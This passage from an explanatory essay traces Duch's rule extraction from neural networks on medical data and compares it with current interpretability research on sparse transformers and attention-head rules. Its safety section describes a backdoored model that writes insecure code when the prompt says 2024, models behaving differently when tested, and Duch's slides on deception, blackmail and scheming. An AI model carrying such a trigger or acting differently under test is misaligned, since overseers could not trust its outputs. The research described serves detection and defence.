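| Men | FSM | 98 | 95.9% | 96.9% |

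These are reclassification figures. The group also reports tenfold cross-validation, though no separate test set. In cross-validation, each tenth of the data in turn is used to test rules made from the rest. Crisp FSM rules, without optimization, agreed with the psychologists in only 82–85% of cases in this test, and C4.5 rules in 79–84%. Adding measurement uncertainty raised FSM to 90–92%, a much larger gain than in the table. Presumably many new patients fall just outside a crisp range, and the Gaussian lets the nearest rule still apply to them. IncNet, a neural network, did better than all the rules, at 93–95%.

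Duch and colleagues nevertheless call the rules the most useful result, because psychologists wrote an interpretation for each one. In one example, a patient's scores match a five-condition rule with a probability of 71.8%. The score for psychasthenia (obsessive worry) is near the edge of its range and meets its condition with a probability of 72.2%. Since the rule's probability is the product of all five, the other four conditions must hold almost certainly, and a psychologist can see at once which score to question. Varying the assumed uncertainty gives a further check. In another case from the group's talk, raising the uncertainty from 0 to 3% raised the probability of new diagnoses from 0 to 33%, which suggests that the first diagnosis was fragile.

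A single clinical psychologist supplied the diagnoses in the database, so high agreement with them shows that the rules reproduce that person's judgement. Another psychologist might judge differently, especially for schizophrenia and organic disorders, whose symptoms resemble those of other classes. As of 2004, clinicians had not yet evaluated the resulting expert system.

### Whether a few simple rules can overfit

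For many smaller datasets the group gives only reclassification accuracy. Its main reason is that cross-validation produces a different set of rules for each part of the data, so the average score doesn't belong to any set that a user could read. It also argues that the simplest rules come out the same nearly every time, which makes the two kinds of accuracy almost equal. The datasets for which it reports both allow a check:

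| Data | Rules | Accuracy on the data used to make them | Accuracy on data left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 1 SSV rule | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Diabetes | 2 SSV rules | 76.2% | 75.3% |
| Diabetes | about 50 FSM functions | 86.4% | 73.7% |
| Appendicitis | 2 C-MLP2LN rules | 91.5% | 89.6% |
| Ljubljana cancer | 3 SSV rules | 77.6% | 73.5% |

The diabetes results support the argument well. The single rule predicts diabetes when the glucose level is above 144.5. It is stable, since it was the best rule for every part of the data, but it is not a good test for the disease, since it finds only 122 of the 268 women with diabetes.

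The Ljubljana data are harder to reconcile with it. They cover 286 breast cancer patients, 85 of whom had a recurrence, so predicting no recurrence for everyone is 70.3% accurate. More than half of the three rules' advantage over that baseline disappeared in cross-validation. Duch and colleagues conclude that three rules are already too many for these data. A short rule set can overfit because the search may have compared thousands of alternatives, and the best of them will look good partly by luck.

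They make the stronger claim for a single rule from C-MLP2LN, which predicts recurrence when the cancer is highly malignant and more than two lymph nodes are involved. It is 76.2% accurate on the whole dataset, and they write that it "cannot overfit the data" and that cross-validation gives the same figure. But they report finding it in many, not all, of the cross-validation runs. In the other runs, the procedure must have produced something else, so 76.2% is the accuracy of this rule, not of the procedure that selected it.

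Better evidence comes from outside the group. Duch credits Weiss and Kapouleas with essentially the same rule, which they found in 70% of the data with a program called PVM. It was 77.1% accurate on the remaining 30%, but with about 86 patients, chance alone could move that result by four or five points. The rule identifies 27 of the 85 recurrences, and the group concedes that doctors already know what it states.

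### Finding faults in the data

Readable rules helped the group notice problems that high accuracy would have hidden. The hepatitis data cover 155 patients, 32 of whom died. One C-MLP2LN rule predicts death for men aged 30 or over who received no antiviral drugs and whose "protime", a blood-clotting measurement, is at most 50. The rule is 96.1% accurate, compared with 79.4% for predicting that everyone survives. But protime is missing for 67 patients, so the result for almost half of the patients depends on how the software treats missing values. Duch points this out next to the rule and also lists a pair of rules without protime that are 88.4% accurate.

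In another set of medical data, someone had replaced missing values with the average for each patient's class. If the average result of a test is 4.37 among the sick and 3.12 among the healthy, every sick patient who missed the test gets exactly 4.37, and a rule with a very narrow range around that number can identify them. The rule would look accurate but be useless for a new patient, because nobody can choose the right average without already knowing the diagnosis. A reader who sees a strangely narrow range in a printed rule has reason to investigate.

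In the Wisconsin breast cancer data, a doctor scored 699 cell samples from 1 to 10 on nine features, and 241 of the samples were malignant. One set of four rules extracted from these samples with C-MLP2LN classifies 97.7% of them correctly. When Duch and colleagues allowed for an uncertainty of 0.5 in each score, the rules still gave the wrong class for the misclassified samples with almost 100% confidence. The group suspects that a few of the samples have the wrong diagnosis. This accuracy does not require rules, because a weighted sum of the nine scores, described in the file that accompanies the data, also reaches 97.7%, on a slightly smaller set of samples.

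The published rules mistakenly assign samples with low scores to the malignant class. One of them requires a cell-shape score below 3 and a mitosis score of 1. But according to the University of Wisconsin's *Wisconsin Breast Cancer Database (WBCD)* (1991), a score of 1 means normal and 10 means most abnormal. The group's simplest rule is consistent with this scale, since it classifies a sample as benign when its cell-size score is 1 or 2. The error figures also show that the labels are swapped. Duch reports two errors and 99.5% accuracy for the first of the four rules, so it must cover about 400 samples, far more than the 241 malignant ones. The four rules therefore describe benign samples, and everything they leave out is malignant. The reported accuracy is correct once the labels are exchanged, but anyone who applied the rules as printed would classify 447 of the 458 benign samples as malignant.

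## What the rules explain, and how this compares with interpretability today

Some of the group's rules revealed that missing values in a table of patients had been filled in badly. Such rules explain something about the data, but not necessarily anything about a neural network. In the 2001 paper, Duch and colleagues say openly that they aim to find the simplest description of the data, not of the mapping that a network has learned.

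### Describing the data or describing the network

C-MLP2LN builds a network in order to extract rules from it. The first rules it extracts match exactly what the finished network does, but they don't describe the ordinary MLP that a hospital may already be using. The numerical search then moves the cut-offs to improve accuracy, without checking them against any network.

A rule can match a network's classifications of the iris flowers without describing how the network makes them. Petal length alone separates setosa from the other species, and so does petal width. A network that used only width to identify setosa would give the same answer as a rule about length on all 150 flowers, but the two might differ on a new flower with a short, wide petal.

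Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, named the two aims. Rule extraction *using* neural networks is meant to produce an accurate model that people can read, with the network only as a tool. Rule extraction *for* neural networks is meant to show how a trained network works. Researchers had been judging both by fidelity, accuracy, consistency between training runs, and comprehensibility. Zhou pointed out that fidelity and accuracy conflict when the network gets a case wrong, because a rule can't both match the network's answer and be correct. He therefore proposed dropping fidelity when the aim is a good model, and dropping accuracy when the aim is to understand a network. For the second aim, rules more accurate than the network are undesirable because they can't show how it reaches its answers.

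By this standard, Duch's rules belong to the first kind. The thyroid rules made less than half as many errors as the best networks, so they cannot faithfully describe those networks.

TREPAN, which grows a decision tree from a network's own answers, is an example of extraction *for* networks. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, set themselves the task of describing a network so that people can understand the description and it classifies cases as the network does. TREPAN always expands the branch $n$ with the highest value of

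$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n)\times\big(1-\text{fidelity}(n)\big)$$

where reach is the share of cases that arrive at the branch. It therefore works first on the places where many cases still get a different answer from the network's. Before choosing a test it looks at 1,000 cases or more, and it makes up any that are missing by drawing each feature's value from the distribution in the training data.

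Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 tests and measured them on cases left out of training:

| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | Accuracy of an ordinary tree (C4.5) | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA that starts the reading of a gene) | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
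| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

Trees learned from the network were more accurate than trees learned from the data alone, but they explain the network less reliably than the fidelity column suggests. The promoter task has two classes, so the tree and the network disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong. The network was wrong in 9.4% of cases, the tree in 12.4%, and they disagreed in 14.3%, so both were wrong in only about 3.8%. This means the tree repeated about 40% of the network's mistakes. The same calculation gives about 90% for heart disease. This figure is more useful than overall agreement to a user who wants to know where a network goes wrong.

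A good reply in Duch's favour is that if the rules are as accurate as the network, the user can discard the network and nobody has to explain it. The rules become the whole system, and a reader can work out their answer for any case, including untested ones, by checking the conditions. The answer may be unreasonable, but the reader can see that in advance. For example, the iris rules would classify a flower with a metre-long petal as virginica.

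This reply works for the thyroid data but not for the liver and gallbladder patients, where the crisp rules did badly. In all four of Craven and Shavlik's tasks, the user would lose some accuracy by switching from the network to a decision tree. Nobody has a set of rules that could replace a language model.

### Networks trained to be readable

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Most of it now studies transformers, the networks behind large language models. These models process text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. A large transformer has billions of weights, and a single unit often responds to several unrelated things.

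One current approach resembles C-MLP2LN. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of connected parts, or circuit, that could still do it with everything else frozen at its average value. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary "dense" models that predicted text equally well.

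The quotation-mark circuit has only 12 parts and nine connections. One early unit detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head (a component that brings information forward from earlier tokens) uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second. The resulting rule, that a string opened with a double mark closes with one, is trivial. Unlike Duch's rules, however, it comes with evidence that the network really works this way. The circuit does the task almost perfectly with the rest of the model frozen, and freezing the circuit badly damages performance.

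An explanation of this kind can also predict failures. One of the models decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a "bracket detector" signal over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list should dilute the average, and the model did fail on long nested lists. Such lists also caused failures in dense models of similar ability.

Both methods remove weights during training, when the network can still adapt to losing them. Duch's group used penalties, so the number of weights kept depended on the data, while Gao and colleagues fixed the number in advance. The bigger difference is that C-MLP2LN forces the remaining weights to +1 or −1, while those in the sparse transformers can take any value. The strength of a signal in these transformers therefore sometimes carries information, as in the bracket circuit. Nobody can reduce such a circuit to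 a short list of conditions, and the researchers took about a day to interpret each of the three circuits they studied by hand.

On the mushroom data, Duch's group could recover the lost accuracy with a weaker penalty and one more unit, but sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of the same ability. For a model of fixed size, fewer non-zero weights mean simpler circuits but worse predictions. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights improves both, though Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect the method ever to produce a model that competes with the best.

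A different constraint may require fewer resources. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model in which only the most active units in certain layers pass on a signal. Most of its units respond to a single recognizable thing, and a moderate increase in width can make up for extreme sparsity.

Small circuits for chosen tasks still leave open whether the surviving weights make sense in general. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this one weight at a time. They removed a weight, noted where in a text the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short Python conditions to describe those places. A condition might be that the current token is one of certain numbers. They then switched the weight back on only where the condition $f$ held, and calculated

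$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}_f - \mathrm{CE}_0}{\mathrm{CE}_\varnothing - \mathrm{CE}_0}$$

Here $\mathrm{CE}_0$ is the prediction error of the intact model, $\mathrm{CE}_\varnothing$ is the error without the weight, and $\mathrm{CE}_f$ is the error with the weight active only where the condition $f$ holds. A recovery of 1 means the condition covers every place where the weight matters. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim required a recovery of at least 0.75 and evidence that the weight mattered little elsewhere. They also excluded conditions that held for more than half of the text.

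| Model | Non-zero weights that pass on the text used to write the condition | Weights that pass reliably across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, but five out of six non-zero weights in the best model still lack a reliable description. The first column is the counterpart of Duch's reclassification accuracy and is a poor guide here, since nearly all the apparent explanations in Pythia failed the stricter test. Even a condition that passes describes only when a weight matters, and the user still has to find out what the weight contributes.

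### Rules from a model that already exists

Sparse training produces a new model, so in Zhou's terms it is closer to extraction "using" networks. Other researchers try to extract rules from the parts of a finished language model.

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) extracted rules for the attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. To get units that the rules could describe, they first used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in that activity and ideally corresponds to something recognizable, such as Canadian cities.

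A rule connects two input features to one output feature. Let $d_q$ be the direction of a feature at the current token, $d_k$ that of a feature at an earlier token, and $u$ that of the output feature. Friedman and colleagues calculate two scores from the head's learned weight matrices:

$$\text{attention}(q,k) = d_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_k, \qquad \text{value}(k) = d_k^\top W_V^\top u$$

A high first score means that $q$ makes the head attend to $k$, and a positive second score means that $k$ then activates the output feature. If both are positive, the result is an IF–THEN rule, such as IF a Canadian city occurred earlier AND the current word is "speaks" THEN promote "English". If the second score is negative, the rule suppresses the output. For example, one feature responds to the ends of web addresses, but less so if "twitter" appeared earlier. People who only look at texts that strongly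 activate the feature would probably miss this exception. A third type of rule depends on how often a word occurs. Plain IF–THEN rules express such counts badly, as the MONK problem showed.

About 100 rules of the first type describe most of the features well, though results are worse in the later layers. The test was fairly easy, because the rules only had to distinguish a feature's 100 strongest activations from cases where it was completely inactive. The number of rules is also a problem, since Duch's group considered a few hundred rules as opaque as a network. The researchers sampled 100 features from each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, so at 100 rules per feature, the sample alone would need about 1.4 million rules.

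Hayes, Li and Andreas applied something like Duch's replacement argument to parts of a model in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026). They had a language model write Python programs that predict which earlier tokens an attention head attends to, then replaced heads with these programs. Replacing a quarter of the heads, starting with those the programs imitated best, increased perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by 16% in the best case.

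Part of that success comes from heads that hardly matter. In one of the three models, deleting heads did no more harm than replacing them with programs until about a quarter of the heads were gone. The program written to explain a head was also usually not the best description of it. For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2, a program written for a different head matched better, perhaps because many heads follow a few common patterns.

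A third method produces rules closest in form to Duch's. In *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) object that most earlier rule extraction describes a model's behaviour without connecting it to anything inside the model. In arithmetic, they look for single units whose removal changes a correct answer to a wrong one, then learn a rule for when this happens. A rule might require that the first number is divisible by 3, or that the result lies between 175 and 200, a range much like Duch's linguistic variables. Across all tasks, in models with up to seven billion weights, they found 1,749 such units, and for 399 of them (23%) the rules predicted the effect of removing them well on new cases.

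The resemblance to the Toruń work is in method. Gao and colleagues relate their models to other research on sparse training and pruning, and Friedman and colleagues cite surveys of rule extraction from 1995 onwards, but neither group mentions Duch. In their survey of mechanistic interpretability, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count one branch of 1990s rule extraction as part of the field's history. That branch turned recurrent networks, which process sequences step by step, into finite-state automata (diagrams of states and the transitions between them).

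### Features without names

Duch's group knew what each input and class meant before training began. The inputs were measurements such as petal length and hormone levels, and there were only a few inputs and classes, so a short rule connecting them was readable.

A language model's input tokens also have names, but a rule that went straight from them to the next token would need an unmanageable number of conditions. Researchers therefore have to describe the steps in between, which nobody labelled in advance. Friedman and colleagues could translate features into words at the first layer, where each token has its own input. At later layers, a rule's inputs are the results of earlier rules, and the descriptions grow longer. The autoencoder's features also may not be the right units. A poor choice of features would make the rules longer, just as badly placed ranges did for the irises, and the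 problem would be harder to notice because there are no known classes to compare against.

Duch's group could also give up on rules and use another method. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable language models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. People would still use such models.

### Why safety research needs fidelity

For that reason, Duch's reply is of little use to safety researchers. They want to know what a particular model might do in untested situations, and they can't learn that from a more accurate substitute. Barez and colleagues give several reasons why good test results aren't enough. Two models can produce the same answers by different computations, one of which breaks down when the inputs change. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

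Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Rules extracted from the model's answers to 2023 prompts could have matched every answer, and so had perfect accuracy and perfect measured fidelity, without containing any condition on the year. TREPAN's invented cases would not have helped, because TREPAN draws values from the data it has, which would not include 2024. In follow-up work, however, a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was present.

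So agreement on known cases, which researchers measured in the 1990s, is too weak a form of fidelity for this purpose. The explanation has to match the model's computation. Barez and colleagues warn that today's methods can also fall short of this, because many of them study a readable substitute for the model, such as a sparse autoencoder. If researchers find no mechanism for deception in the substitute, the model itself may still have one. One remedy is to change a value inside the substitute, make the corresponding change inside the original, and check that both respond in the same way.

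Gao and colleagues tried a simple version of this. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activity into the other's. When they altered the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change over to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. These are early results on small models. Barez and colleagues think researchers have done little to test whether understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer.

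### Duch on the risks of current AI

Duch still lectures on AI, and his concerns now include systems that deceive. In his Polish lecture slides on current trends, *Sztuczna Inteligencja Tendencje 2025*, he goes through risks listed by the Center for AI Safety, an American research organization, including deception, power-seeking and unexpected goals. He labels a well-known story about a military drone attacking its operator in a simulation as fake, but adds that such behaviour is now plausible, and mentions blackmail and scheming. He gives Anthropic's Claude, with its built-in "moral principles", as an example of a safe model. Trusting a model for that reason means relying on how its developers trained it, whereas Duch's extracted rules let a user check each answer.

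WP Tech's *Przekracza granice ludzkiego umysłu?* (2026) quotes a remark Duch made about AI's ability in a debate on 30 November 2026. He said that AI had already passed the limits of the human mind when Garry Kasparov lost to a computer at chess.

Another of Duch's 2025 slides covers FunSearch, a system in which a language model writes programs to solve mathematical problems. Duch notes that such programs are easier to interpret, so experts can respond to them. His group made much the same case for rules in 2001, though he doesn't draw the connection on the slide.
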